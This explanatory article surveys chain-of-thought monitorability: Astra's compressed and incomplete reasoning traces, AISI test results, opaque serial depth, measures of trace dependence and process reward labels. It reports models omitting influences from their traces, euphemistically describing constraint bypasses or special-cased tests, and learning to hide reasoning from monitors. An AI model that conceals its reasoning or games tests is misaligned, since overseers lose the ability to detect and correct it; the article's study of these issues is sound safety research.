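Trace length did not explain everything. In health questions that test the influence of a patient's opinion, changing the question shifted Astra's answers, but even its longer traces gave reasons that seemed independent of the change. Such a trace is fully readable but still omits an influence on the answer. Oddly, Astra's final answers to these questions acknowledged the influence more often than Sol's did, so a monitor could learn more about it from Astra's answers than from Sol's, but less from Astra's traces.

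The wording also lost some clarity. On the impossible coding tasks, Sol tended to state outright that it was bypassing a constraint, whereas Astra often described the same workaround as ordinary code modularization. OpenAI considers this mildly euphemistic but not necessarily deliberate. Any programmer could read the wording, so checking only whether the text makes sense would miss the problem.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the legibility of Astra's reasoning before release and found that Astra writes in a more compressed style than Sol or the earlier GPT-5.5. Readers can generally understand the raw traces, but phrases with no clear meaning are more common, and AISI expects that context would explain only some of them. These findings come from single exchanges, and AISI has preliminary evidence that the traces become less legible later in long tasks. AISI had little time for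 its tests, so these are early impressions.

The system card prints a Sol trace that shows how far compression can go before a text becomes unreadable. One third of the particles in a beam reach a detector, and the model must find the Lorentz factor, a measure of how close they are to the speed of light, at which two thirds would. After a few lines about its instructions, Sol's whole derivation is "20×ln(3)÷ln(3÷2)≈54.2→(A)". A physicist will recognize the law of exponential decay behind it, and anyone with a calculator can check the arithmetic, but the trace never mentions decay or explains why the ratio of logarithms is relevant. (The test also restricted Sol's use of capital letters, which probably encouraged it to write symbols.)

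A readable raw trace does not help outsiders who cannot see it. AISI had planned to monitor the model through the summaries OpenAI supplies in place of the raw text, but its testers found that these were often missing, with up to 80% absent in long simulated cyberattacks.

These losses would matter less if overseers could make up for them with other evidence. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability broadly enough to include evidence from actions and outputs, and monitors that read only actions and outputs did better on Astra than on Sol. But some of that improvement was an artifact of the tests, and monitors that could read everything, including the trace, still generally did worse on Astra.

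AISI sees a trend that extends beyond Astra. In May 2026, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues warned in *Loss of Oversight*, drawing on 25 interviews with experts, that the foundations of oversight would probably erode unless somebody intervened. In its tests of new models, AISI then tracked the properties that make models monitorable. In December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) that many of these properties were weakening, some faster than they had expected. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), AISI still considers monitoring useful but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

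### The dispute over the cause

OpenAI says Astra's traces are shorter because the model is less inclined to put its reasoning into words and has less need to, since it can do far more without a trace than its predecessors could. The company is fairly confident that grading the traces put no significant direct pressure on the model. Tomek Korbak, a lead author of the 2025 paper on monitorability who was then at OpenAI, attributed the shorter traces to a jump in intelligence and ruled out both rewards on the trace and changes in the model's architecture.

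*Astra is hard to monitor*, a commentary on the release, accepts that greater ability explains much of the decline but argues that something else must have contributed, because the decline was larger than earlier trends would predict and the commentary found nobody who had predicted it. Its second argument is that Astra has much more control over the content of its traces and gained it especially during reinforcement learning, whereas OpenAI had reported in March 2026 that models had little such control and that further training reduced it. Texts about developers monitoring traces may also have entered the training data and affected what models write.

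Recurrent depth is the most contentious of the suspected threats to readable reasoning. In this design, a model passes its input through some of the same layers more than once before it writes the next token, so it can compute more without writing anything down. Astra reportedly uses a small amount of recurrent depth, and OpenAI believes the effect on monitorability has been minimal.

The commentary also notes that monitorability fell most where the reasoning might look bad, as in destructive actions and health advice. Astra's traces do leave out more in these cases, but that could be because the tasks need little written reasoning, and the commentary acknowledges that greater ability alone could produce the same pattern. Its trend argument also relies partly on AISI's estimate of what Astra can solve without a trace, which AISI warned could be too high if the test problems had appeared in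 Astra's training data.

In November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) gave each side some support. It studied two warning signs, a model's ability to reason without a trace and its control over what the trace contains. Lower perplexity, which means less uncertainty about the next token, improved reasoning without a trace, and so did some changes in architecture. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could increase control over the trace. OpenAI calls both signs imperfect, but concludes that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their traces.

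The system card ruled out architecture only as an explanation for Astra's greater control over its trace, so these findings don't contradict it. They make it harder to dismiss architecture as a cause of the wider decline, but they don't show how much recurrent depth contributed in Astra.

If perplexity is the main cause, the problem will be difficult to avoid, because pretraining is designed to lower perplexity. draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects evidence that models with lower perplexity are consistently better at working without a trace, and argues that changes in architecture can add to the effect. But newer models differ from older ones in many ways, so this correlation cannot isolate the effect of perplexity. A model that can work without a trace may also still write one. Something else has to make it write less, and a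 length penalty is an obvious candidate, since it rewards the model for omitting steps it can do without. If length penalties are responsible, developers have more control over the problem than the perplexity argument suggests.

Outsiders have little information for settling the dispute. In 2025, Korbak and colleagues urged developers to consider how their decisions affect monitorability. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, points out that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, co-wrote that paper, and that the European Union's code of practice turns the paper's request for evaluations into a report to the EU's AI Office. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* tracks the decline from the outside, where researchers cannot vary a developer's training to find the cause. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* proposes that developers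 publish four indicators: how natural their models' traces are, how faithful the traces are, how well monitors detect misbehaviour, and how much reading the trace improves detection. Its audit of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind found that none publishes all four.

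## Whether the answer is computed in the written steps

A trace can be readable and complete even if the model didn't use it to reach its answer. Models trained on swapped traces are the clearest case, because a short calculation shows how little the content of their traces can contribute to the answer.

Call the question X, the training trace T and the answer Y. Shuffling the traces at random makes T independent of X and Y together, so p(X, Y, T) = p(X, Y) × p(T). The probability of the answer, given both the question and the trace, is then

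p(Y | X, T) = p(X, Y) p(T) / (p(X) p(T)) = p(Y | X)

Training adjusts a model to give high probability to the answers in its data. On average, no predictor can do better than one that gives each answer its true probability given the question and the trace. When the steps are meaningless, that probability doesn't depend on the trace's content. The best predictor therefore ignores that content and computes the answer from the question in the network's layers.

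The argument holds even if the trace is not fully independent of the question, as long as the trace adds no information about the answer. Puduppully and colleagues gave each problem a trace from another problem with the same number of operations, so the trace indicated the problem's length. But the question already contains that information, so the trace still added nothing about the answer. Matching the lengths did not improve accuracy.

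At test time the model writes its own trace after reading the question, so it could in principle include useful information in the trace. Training doesn't encourage this, since the best imitation of shuffled traces is also independent of the question. But the maze models could also do intermediate work in the answer itself, because a path takes many tokens and a model can use the part it has already written to choose the next cell. Their success therefore doesn't show that a model can find a whole path before it writes any of the answer.

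The calculation proves that a model can compute the answer without using the written steps, but not that models trained on valid steps do so. In a valid trace for the salt-marsh problem, the last line gives 14. A model can predict the answer perfectly by copying that 14 or by working it out again from the question. Both methods give the same answer on every training example, so the data cannot distinguish them. Copying is much easier to learn, and on long problems it may be the only method that works. Swapped traces make copying useless, so a model trained on them must work from the question to learn anything. Determining which method a model trained on valid traces uses requires altering the trace and checking whether the answer changes.

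### How much fits between two tokens

On some problems, a transformer's architecture largely forces it to compute the answer in the written steps. A transformer processes each token through a stack of layers. Each layer uses the output of the layer below, for that token and earlier ones, so information moves up through the layers and forward through the text but never back down. A result from the top layer can return to the bottom layer only as a written token.

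Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, measure how much sequential computation a model can do between one token and the next. They break the computation into simple operations, such as adding or multiplying two numbers, and find the longest chain in which each operation needs the result of the one before. They do this rather than count layers, which would be simpler, because people disagree about what counts as a layer.

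A tiny network might have one input, two hidden layers of four neurons each, and one output. Each neuron in the first hidden layer multiplies the input by a weight and applies a simple function to the result, which takes two steps in sequence. Each neuron in the second layer multiplies four numbers by weights at the same time, adds the products in pairs over two rounds, and applies the function again, which takes four more steps. The output takes three steps, with one round of multiplication and two of addition. The depth is 2 + 4 + 3 = 9, although the network carries out 47 operations, because most of them happen in parallel.

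Opaque serial depth is the greatest depth between one readable point and the next, counting the question, the answer and every token of the trace as readable. Strictly, it is the depth of the shallowest circuit of reasonable size that computes the same function. The size limit rules out a giant lookup table, which could replace a long calculation with a shallow search. Nobody knows how to find the shallowest circuit for a real model, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues construct a circuit that computes the function and report its depth as an upper bound.

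For Google's Gemma 3 27B, the bound on sequential operations per token is 11,322 + 20 × log₂ S, where S is the number of tokens in the context. At the maximum context length, the bound is 11,662, and halving the context would lower it by only 20. A trace of 1,000 tokens raises the total to nearly 12 million sequential operations, but any chain of more than 11,662 has to pass through written text.

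This is an upper limit, and trained models stay far below it. The five small sums in the salt-marsh problem would use very little of a depth in the thousands. Yet the iGSM model that wrote no trace failed most fifteen-operation problems, though it was a much smaller network than Gemma. The calculation could probably fit into its layers, but training didn't find a way to fit it there.

The number of steps people usually write for a problem is also a poor guide to how many sequential steps it requires. An A* log may run to thousands of tokens, each following from the last, but a method that works on all of a maze's cells at once can solve it in far fewer rounds. In the first round, the method records which cells are one step apart. In each later round, it joins pairs of known routes end to end, which doubles the distance covered. Ten doublings reach 1,024 steps, which is enough for any shortest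 path through the 900 cells of a 30-by-30 grid. No experiment has shown that the maze models work like this, but a model could find a path this way while its text described something else.

Experiments with filler tokens show the difference between more room for parallel calculations and more depth for sequential ones. In 2024, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman trained small transformers to write a row of dots before deciding, for instance, whether any three items in a list add up to zero. A list of twelve items contains 220 possible triples, and no triple's sum depends on another's, so a model can use the layers above the dots to check many triples at the same time. The models learned to do this only with carefully targeted training. Dots cannot help with a chain of dependent calculations, because a dot is the same whatever the model has just computed and so carries no result back to the bottom layer.

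A swapped trace can help the model no more than the dots do, apart from what the model learns in training from seeing legal searches of other mazes. On iGSM it didn't help, since the model with swapped traces was less accurate than the one with no trace.

### Designs that let hidden results flow back

The argument from depth holds only while written tokens are how information gets back to the lower layers. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also calculate how depth grows in other designs. In the table, L is the number of layers, D is the number of values in each internal vector, and C is the number of steps in the trace. The formulas omit constant factors.

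| Design | Longest calculation between readable points |
|---|---|
| Standard transformer | L × (log S + log D) |
| Recurrent blocks, which pass a hidden state from token to token | (L + S) × log D |
| Latent trace, in which the model feeds its final state back to itself without choosing a word | C × L × (log S + log D) |
| Unreadable memory that persists between uses | no limit in terms of L, S and D |

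Sheffield and others at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, have made the measure easier to apply. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, estimate the depth of a standard transformer as

L × (4 log₂ D + log₂ S + 17)

with each logarithm rounded up. A model with 60 layers, 4,096 values in each vector and a context of 131,072 tokens has a depth of 60 × (48 + 17 + 17) = 4,920. If it runs its layers twice before each token, as a looped or recurrent-depth model does, the depth doubles to 9,840. If it feeds its final state back to itself for 1,000 steps without writing a word, the depth is 4.92 million.

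Looping a few times is therefore a much smaller change than reasoning in hidden states, although both weaken the same safeguard. No open-weight model that reasons in text has a depth above 17,000 by this measure, and depth has grown slowly in recent years. Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI says the depth of the company's current models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Sheffield and colleagues point out that Astra could still be two or three times as deep as its immediate predecessors, because those may have been shallower than GPT-4.

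That would be a modest change in itself. *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?* (Kahn, 2026) reports that several of the experts who spoke to Kahn worried less about Astra than about the precedent. They feared that other companies would copy the technique and take it further, until models did all their reasoning without any of it being visible. Pachocki replied that monitoring traces may well get harder, but for reasons that don't depend on such changes in architecture.

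The numbers also depend on what counts as readable. DiffusionGemma, a Google model, drafts a block of text and refines it over several rounds, passing draft tokens and numerical vectors from one round to the next. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) puts its depth at 28.6 times that of the corresponding Gemma model if an overseer can't interpret what passes between rounds, and 1.1 times if they can.

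In such cases, Sheffield and colleagues count a model's tokens as readable if the model first learned them by imitating human text and nobody has since changed what kind of data they represent. Developers can apply this rule before training, which helps them decide what to build. But the rule counts a token as readable even if later training has turned the trace into gibberish. Low depth therefore means that a long calculation must pass through written tokens, not that anyone can follow them. The measure also gives DeepSeek-V4-Pro a high depth because of operations that run in a long sequence but involve very little computation. Sheffield and colleagues consider this a flaw in their definition.

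### Measuring how much the answer depends on the trace

A model has to use its text when a problem exceeds the model's depth limit. Below that limit, researchers have to test whether it does. Yu and colleagues do this with measures of causal importance and sufficiency, which fit the notation of the swapped-trace calculation. Causal importance concerns whether the answer Y depends on the trace T when the question X is fixed, and sufficiency concerns whether Y still depends on X when T is fixed.

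If a trace has n tokens, and pₖ is the probability of the answer when the model has to reply straight after token k, the causal importance of reasoning (CIR) is

CIR = (1/n) × [JS(p₁, pₙ) + JS(p₂, pₙ) + … + JS(pₙ, pₙ)]

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. Each distribution here has only two outcomes, the answer or anything else, so the divergence can be written with the entropy H(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p):

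JS(a, b) = H((a + b)/2) − (H(a) + H(b))/2

Suppose a trace has four tokens, and the probability of the answer after each is 0.1, 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. The divergences from the final 0.9 are 0.368, 0.368, 0.102 and 0, so CIR is about 0.21 nats (natural-log units). If the probability is 0.9 after every token, all the divergences are zero and so is CIR. CIR cannot exceed ln 2, or about 0.69.

If T′ is the trace with the answer deleted, and ŷ is GPT-4o-mini's reply to whatever it is shown, the sufficiency of reasoning (SR) is

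SR = 1 if ŷ(X, T′) = ŷ(T′), and 0 otherwise

A model trained on swapped traces should fail both tests. Its answer would hardly change as the trace grew, and a reader given only the trace about canned peas could not work out from it how many bones a shark has.

A low CIR is weaker evidence than it may seem, because the measure averages over the length of the trace. In a trace of 100 tokens, the answer's probability might be 0.1 after each of the first ten and 0.9 after each of the rest. The early tokens produce the whole increase, and the later ones may only check the result, yet CIR is 0.037. Even a score of zero shows only that the model could have stopped early. It might still rely on the later text. If someone changed the 14 in the last line of the salt-marsh trace to 13, a model that had already worked out 14 might copy the 13.

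### What answer rewards do to dependence

When Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B with answer rewards, CIR fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and SR fell on 17. By the end of training, 18 tasks had a CIR below 0.1. Larger gains in accuracy tended to come with larger gains in SR, with a rank correlation of 0.57. For CIR, the correlation was only 0.17, which could easily be chance.

Yu and colleagues interpret a CIR close to zero as a sign that the model had effectively chosen its answer before it began the trace. Their next experiment is more convincing, because a low average can hide a few important tokens. They repeated the training but changed the prompt so that the model answered immediately, without writing any reasoning. On tasks where both CIR and SR had ended below 0.15, the models that wrote traces were on average about 5 percentage points less accurate than those that didn't. On the other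 tasks, the models that wrote traces were 18 points more accurate.

A further experiment provides evidence against the idea that those tasks don't need a trace. Yu and colleagues picked eight tasks with CIR and SR near zero, including rotating a matrix, counting bits and solving small sudokus. They had o3-mini, a stronger OpenAI model, write explanations as if for a student, and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B on these explanations without the final answers. Then they ran the same reinforcement learning as before.

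Without the explanations, CIR fell from about 0.1 to 0.05 and accuracy levelled off at around 30%. With 64 or 512 explanations, CIR rose to about 0.4, and models given the larger sets reached accuracies of roughly 50% to 63%. The model had been ignoring its text on tasks where better text would have helped. Part of the gain may come from what the explanations taught about the tasks, since o3-mini was showing how to solve them. Even so, a developer can't tell from the task alone whether a model will use its trace, because that also depends on the traces the model can already write when reinforcement learning begins. Developers can also raise CIR or SR by adding it to the reward.

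The models were small and had little previous training in writing long traces, and most of the tasks were puzzles. A model that has trained on many worked solutions before reinforcement learning is closer to the fine-tuned version of this experiment than to the original.

### Text that continues after the answer has settled

Cutting a trace short forces the model to answer mid-sentence, which it doesn't normally do. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, avoid this by reading the model's internal state while it writes. They studied nine open models on seven reasoning benchmarks. At the end of each step they applied the logit lens, which runs the model's output layer on its internal activations as if it had to choose its next word there. They counted the model as committed once the correct answer's probability exceeded 0.3, then checked whether the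 trace had stated that answer yet.

Commitment and text agreed on 61.9% of steps on average. Agreement varied far more between benchmarks than between models. For Qwen2.5-32B, it was 89.7% on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning across many subjects, but 4.4% on ProsQA, a planning exercise. Training on traces from DeepSeek-R1 didn't reliably improve agreement. Li, Yang and colleagues compared Qwen2.5 models with versions trained on these traces and found that agreement barely changed at 7 billion parameters, rose from 50.1% to 55.7% at 14 billion, and fell from 66.3% to 55.7% at 32 billion.

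They then sorted the mismatches by type. The most common type, at 58.0% of detections, was a step in which the internal signal hardly moved while the text still read as deliberation. They call these steps "confabulated", but only as a label for the timing. In 314 responses containing such steps, the committed answer never changed during any of those steps. Replacing their text changed accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points, well within chance. The replacement test matters most here because it shows that these passages made no measurable difference to the result, whereas the internal readings show only when an answer became visible.

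The 58% is a share of the mismatches, so it doesn't measure how much of all written reasoning does nothing. Early text in a trace may also contribute to the answer even when later text does not. For example, a model may work out an answer in its first six lines and restate it in the next twenty. The settled signal in those twenty lines would then come from the first six.

The threshold is also easy to meet for some questions. If there are only two possible answers, a model with no idea which is right may give each a probability near 0.5, and the method would count it as committed. The method tracks only the correct answer, so it counts a model that has firmly settled on a wrong one as uncommitted.

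In one of their results, models tended to gain the most accuracy from writing a trace in the settings where the trace's timing least matched their internal state. A trace can improve accuracy even if it doesn't show when the model reached its answer. A few early steps may provide most of the benefit, or the extra tokens may give the model room to compute, as the dots did. An overseer therefore can't assume from a large benefit that the trace is an accurate record.

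### What frontier models solve without a trace

Developers can also find out how much a model needs its trace by removing it. *Measuring no CoT math time horizon (single forward pass)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) does this with easy mathematics problems. The model has to answer immediately, and the result is a time horizon, which is the human solving time at which the model gets half the problems right. The human times are rough, because Claude Opus 4.5 estimated how long each problem would take the median AIME participant.

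According to 凤凰网, AISI found in December 2026 that GPT-6 Astra could solve, without written working, problems that would take strong competition students about 40 minutes. The hardest problems any earlier model in its tests could solve this way would take such students about 6 minutes. Both times are estimates of the problems' difficulty.

A student's forty minutes of work can't be equated with forty minutes of hidden reasoning, because the student spends much of that time looking for an approach and doing arithmetic, while a model may recognize the type of problem at once and carry out several calculations in parallel. If Astra is at most two or three times as deep as its predecessors, greater depth seems unlikely to account for a nearly sevenfold increase in human solution time, although nobody knows how the two should scale together. Better use of similar depth probably explains a good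 part of the increase, which fits OpenAI's finding that models with lower perplexity reason better without a trace. draganover wants every frontier developer to publish how its models' perplexity relates to their no-trace time horizons, as OpenAI has done.

A high no-trace score shows what a model can do when it has to answer at once, but the model may still work the problem out in the text when it is free to write. The score does remove one reason for trusting the trace. An overseer can no longer argue that Astra needed its written steps to solve a problem that would take a strong student half an hour.

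Models still have some trouble hiding their reasoning on longer tasks. AISI also told models to leave particular content out of their written reasoning. Recent models did this better than earlier ones, but struggled to keep it up once the reasoning ran to tens of thousands of words. Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite similar experiments, in which models that could succeed only by writing out their reasoning struggled to hide what they were doing from a monitor. They expect that fine-tuning could eventually teach a model to do this, since a transformer can in theory conceal a calculation in ordinary-looking text.

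### Which tasks put the work in the text

When a model can solve a problem within its layers, the written steps may only describe an answer it already has. Even a model with 124 million parameters could solve short iGSM problems this way, and Astra can solve some hard competition mathematics this way. Supervising the steps can still make them more accurate or more useful to a reader, but there is no reason to assume that it changes how the model gets the answer.

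When a problem has many independent parts, such as checking every triple in a list, a model may need a long trace without needing any particular words in it. A drop in accuracy when the trace is removed is therefore not enough to show that the model uses what it wrote. A better test keeps the trace the same length but changes its content, for example by altering an intermediate value and checking whether the answer changes to match.

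The case for reading the trace is strongest when each result depends on the one before and the chain is too long for the model's layers to compute in one pass. The model then has to store intermediate results in its text, and a wrong value can make every later result wrong. The iGSM results on long problems suggest this, as do Yu and colleagues' results on geometry problems, where CIR rose during training.

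How long a chain must be before this applies depends on the model and will change with training. Researchers have taught models to carry out several steps of a trace in a single pass, and Sheffield and colleagues note that this makes fuller use of a model's existing serial depth without increasing it. A developer who found that one model needed written steps for a task would therefore have to test the next model too.

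A single task can include some reasoning that the model has to write out and some that it doesn't. A programming job may need thousands of tokens of planning and debugging that the model could not do in its layers alone. But deciding to special-case a failing test takes almost no computation, so the model could do it without writing anything down. The written reasoning could therefore causally shape nearly all of the program and still omit the one decision that an overseer wanted to see.

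## How step scores treat a wrong step that leads to a right answer

What a process reward model learns to score depends heavily on how its training steps were labeled. In the manatee slip, for example, a step uses the wrong 21. Anyone who compares the step with the problem will mark it wrong, but a method that labels steps by where they lead will label it right because the final answer is correct.

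### Four sources of labels

People can judge the steps. Lightman and colleagues had labellers mark each step positive, negative or neutral, with neutral for steps that were subtly misleading, or valid but unhelpful. A language model can also judge the steps if its prompt contains the problem and the solution. If a problem is described formally, a program can check whether each step follows, as iGSM's checker does.

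The fourth method needs only the correct final answer. In *Math-Shepherd*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) defined the quality of a step as "its potential to deduce the correct answer". They measured this by cutting a solution off after the step, having a model finish it several times, and checking how many of these continuations reached the known answer. The soft label is the share that reach it, and the hard label is "good" if at least one does. If three of eight continuations succeed, for example, the soft label is 0.375 and the hard label is "good". For their main dataset, they sampled eight continuations per step and used hard labels.

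This costs much less than paying people, but a ten-step solution still takes 80 continuations. *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025) describes how another method, OmegaPRM, reduces the work by using binary search to find the first mistake. In a sixteen-step solution, the search tests only four or five positions. It assumes that the score drops at the first mistake and stays down, and this assumption fails if the model can recover from the mistake.

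### Why continuations measure promise

An extreme case shows what can go wrong. What follows is a derivation, not an experiment. Suppose a model's answer ignores its trace, as the answers of the maze models trained on swapped traces seem to, and suppose it solves a given maze 83% of the time. Cut its trace after any step k and let it continue. Since the answer doesn't depend on the steps,

P(right answer | maze, steps 1 to k) = P(right answer | maze) = 0.83

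Every prefix therefore has a true score of 0.83, whether its steps are valid, invalid or about another maze. With eight independent continuations, a step gets the hard label "bad" only if all eight fail, and the chance of that is

0.17⁸ ≈ 0.0000007

or about one step in 1.4 million. Soft labels would vary a little more, with a standard deviation of 0.13, but only through luck in the sampling. On this maze, the chance that a step is valid is the same after a good label as before it, so the label carries no information about validity.

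The hard labels would fail even if the model were less accurate. A model that guessed at random on four-option questions would be right a quarter of the time, and 90% of its steps would still be labeled "good". The labels would also fail if 83% were only an average across mazes. If the model always solved 83% of mazes and never solved the others, every step would be labeled good in the first group and bad in the second, so the labels would show which mazes are hard but not which steps are valid.

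The result covers any step label computed only from outcomes. *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (2026) favours steps that move the model towards the known answer, and its labels train better error detectors than continuation labels do. In the extreme case, however, no step moves the model towards or away from that answer. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* describes another method, PRIME, which derives a step reward from outcome labels without step annotation and so would have no additional information about the steps in that case.

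A continuation score is closer to a measure of how much a step affects the outcome than of whether the step is valid. If the scores stay flat along a trace, either the model isn't using the text or it can solve the problem from scratch at any point.

Most models depend on their traces to some extent, so real continuation labels carry some information about validity, but they can still rank a mistaken step above a sound one. Suppose a model repairs a certain mistake in a third of its continuations. With eight continuations, the mistaken step has a 96% chance of a good label. A sound step in a problem that the model finishes correctly only one time in ten has a 57% chance. Soft labels have the same problem, since they would average 0.33 for the mistake and 0.1 for the sound step.

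Wang, Li and colleagues tested their labels on 160 steps from GSM8K that they had judged by hand. With four continuations per step, the hard labels matched their judgments 86% of the time. Agreement fell with more continuations, which they attribute to wrong steps being labeled good. This is expected, since each extra continuation gives a wrong step another chance to reach the right answer. How good 86% is depends on how many of the steps were correct. If 80% were, labeling every step good would give 80% agreement.

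They also found that labels were noticeably worse when the model writing the continuations had not trained on the questions, and they recommend training it on them first. That makes sense as a way to avoid bad labels on sound steps, but a model that has learned the questions is also more likely to reach the right answer after a wrong step.

How likely a step is to lead to a right answer may be the right thing to measure when choosing among answers. In one test, a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 wrote 256 solutions to each of 500 MATH problems. Math-Shepherd picked a solution with the right answer for 44.5% of the problems, compared with 40.4% for an outcome reward model and 39.4% for taking the most common answer. The scores can therefore find right answers, but this test didn't measure whether they find wrong steps.

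### How well trained scorers find the wrong step

*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is a test for that. It contains 3,400 solutions by twelve open models to problems from GSM8K, MATH and two olympiad-level sets, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. People with doctoral-level training in mathematics marked the first wrong step in each solution or recorded that there was none. Among solutions with right answers, the share with a wrong step was 3.5% on GSM8K, 18.8% on MATH, 32.2% on OlympiadBench and 51.8% on Omni-MATH. Lee and Hockenmaier cite the Omni-MATH figure. The test counts a missing but necessary justification as an error, so some of the wrong steps contain no false statement.

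A scorer's final score, F1, is the harmonic mean of the share of flawed solutions in which it finds the first error and the share of correct solutions it passes. F1 is low if either share is low. A scorer trained on the labels in the maze derivation would learn to approve every step, so it would pass every correct solution but find no errors, and its F1 would be 0.

Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, used this test to compare sources of labels. They trained a separate copy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct on each. Two of the datasets contain the same 860,000 solutions, one labelled using eight continuations per step and the other using a larger model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, as judge. The human labels come from Lightman and colleagues. "Best of 8" is how often the solution a scorer picks from eight has the right answer,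 averaged over seven benchmarks. All figures except the number of solutions are percentages or F1 scores out of 100.

| Source of step labels | Solutions | Best of 8 | Omni-MATH: errors found | Omni-MATH: correct solutions passed | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuations, Math-Shepherd's data | 440,000 | 64.3 | 4.0 | 95.0 | 28.9 |
| Continuations, new data | 860,000 | 65.9 | 12.1 | 54.4 | 40.1 |
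| Model judge, same new data | 860,000 | 65.3 | 22.3 | 95.4 | 46.5 |
| People | 264,000 | 64.9 | 29.8 | 86.3 | 56.5 |

Human labels gave the best error detector with the least data, although the labellers had seen only MATH problems. Continuation labels did best on GSM8K, with an F1 of 74.0 against 68.2 for human labels, but fell behind as the problems got harder. On Omni-MATH, the scorer trained on Math-Shepherd's data approved nearly everything, while the one trained on the new data marked errors in almost half of the correct solutions. The maze derivation describes only the excessive approval. The false errors are what you would expect if sound steps on hard problems often get bad labels because the model can't finish the solution.

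The labels rank differently in the best-of-8 column. The scorer trained on the new continuation data came first, but none of the four matched the 66.2% scored by taking the most common answer. This test grades the chosen solution only by its final answer, so it doesn't penalize a scorer for approving the manatee slip. It may even penalize a strict scorer for marking that solution down, since the answer is right. The best-known results in favour of process reward models, including those of Lightman and colleagues, come from tests of this kind, so they are weak evidence that such models recognize valid reasoning.

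Zhang and colleagues then picked out the 521 ProcessBench solutions that have a right answer and a wrong step. The next table shows how often different scorers found the error. It leaves out GSM8K, which has only seven such cases. The scorers in the first three rows start from the same 7-billion-parameter model.

| Source of step labels | MATH (94 cases) | OlympiadBench (161) | Omni-MATH (259) |
|---|---|---|---|
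| Continuations, Math-Shepherd's data | 9.6% | 4.3% | 1.2% |
| People | 50.0% | 31.7% | 28.2% |
| Continuations and model judge, where they agree | 68.1% | 48.4% | 56.0% |
| The same, with a 72-billion-parameter scorer | 76.6% | 62.7% | 64.5% |

The scorer trained on Math-Shepherd's labels caught about 19 of the 521. The best results came from keeping a solution for training only if the labels from the continuations and from the model judge had the first error at the same step. In one experiment this left about 40% of the data, and the scorer trained on it did about as well as one trained on all the judge's labels. The filter probably removes most cases like the manatee slip, since the judge's labels would mark the step wrong and the continuation labels would not. The scorer must then learn to recognize harmless errors largely from examples of harmful ones, and it catches them more than half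 the time.

A scorer can also end up scoring the answer rather than the steps. Whole solutions are often scored by their lowest step score or by the product of all their step scores. For Math-Shepherd and three other open process reward models, the lowest score fell on the final step, which usually contains the answer, in more than 40% of solutions. Multiplying continuation scores makes little sense. If every step in the maze example scores 0.83, the product is 0.39 for a five-step trace and 0.16 for a ten-step trace, although the model is equally likely to be right after either. Zhang and colleagues found that for scorers trained on continuations, using only the last step's score worked better.

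More recent work has not removed the need for real step labels. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) reports a 9.2% improvement over an ordinary process reward model on ProcessBench, but concludes that annotated steps remain particularly important for that benchmark. In its experiments, a scorer trained on pseudo-labels had a very low F1.

### Whether scorers compare the steps with the question

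A scorer that checked only whether the steps fit together would miss the manatee mistake and would also approve a coherent trace about canned peas.

Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, tested how much reward models use the question when scoring a solution. "Causality" in the title means whether a solution follows from its question, not the causal importance of a trace. They had models write several solutions to each problem, then had a reward model pick one with the question intact, removed or replaced by another. The table shows the percentage of picked solutions with the right answer, averaged over four mathematics benchmarks, with 16 solutions per problem for Qwen and eight for Llama.

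| Solutions written by | Scorer | No selection | Question intact | Question removed | Question replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | process, 1.5B | 64.4 | 66.5 | 66.1 | 65.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | process, 7B | 64.4 | 67.4 | 67.2 | 64.7 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | process, 8B | 24.8 | 33.0 | 31.1 | 23.2 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | outcome, 8B | 24.8 | 35.2 | 32.2 | 24.0 |

Xu and colleagues conclude that reward models mainly judge coherence. Removing the question made little difference in absolute terms, but the Qwen scorers had added only two or three points to begin with. For the Llama solutions, where selection helped far more, most of the benefit remained without the question, but the outcome scorer lost between a quarter and a third of it and the process scorer lost just under a quarter.

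Replacing the question hurt selection much more than deleting it did, and for Llama it made selection worse than no selection. Changing the numbers in a question also shifted the scores more than deleting the question. The scorers evidently compare the solution with the question when there is one. They may still work without it because solutions tend to restate the problem. It may also help that all the solutions in a group address the same problem, so a scorer can rank them by their internal quality. That works for picking answers, but it offers little protection against a step that reads well and uses the wrong quantity.

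### Why DeepSeek gave up on step scores

DeepSeek had unusual experience with continuation labels, since Peiyi Wang, the first author of *Math-Shepherd*, contributed to that work as an intern there. *DeepSeek-R1* lists process reward models among the company's unsuccessful attempts. The company found that steps are hard to define and judge, and that using a scorer risks reward hacking. It also objected that labels from models may not be good enough, human labelling doesn't scale, and retraining the scorer takes more computing and complicates the process.

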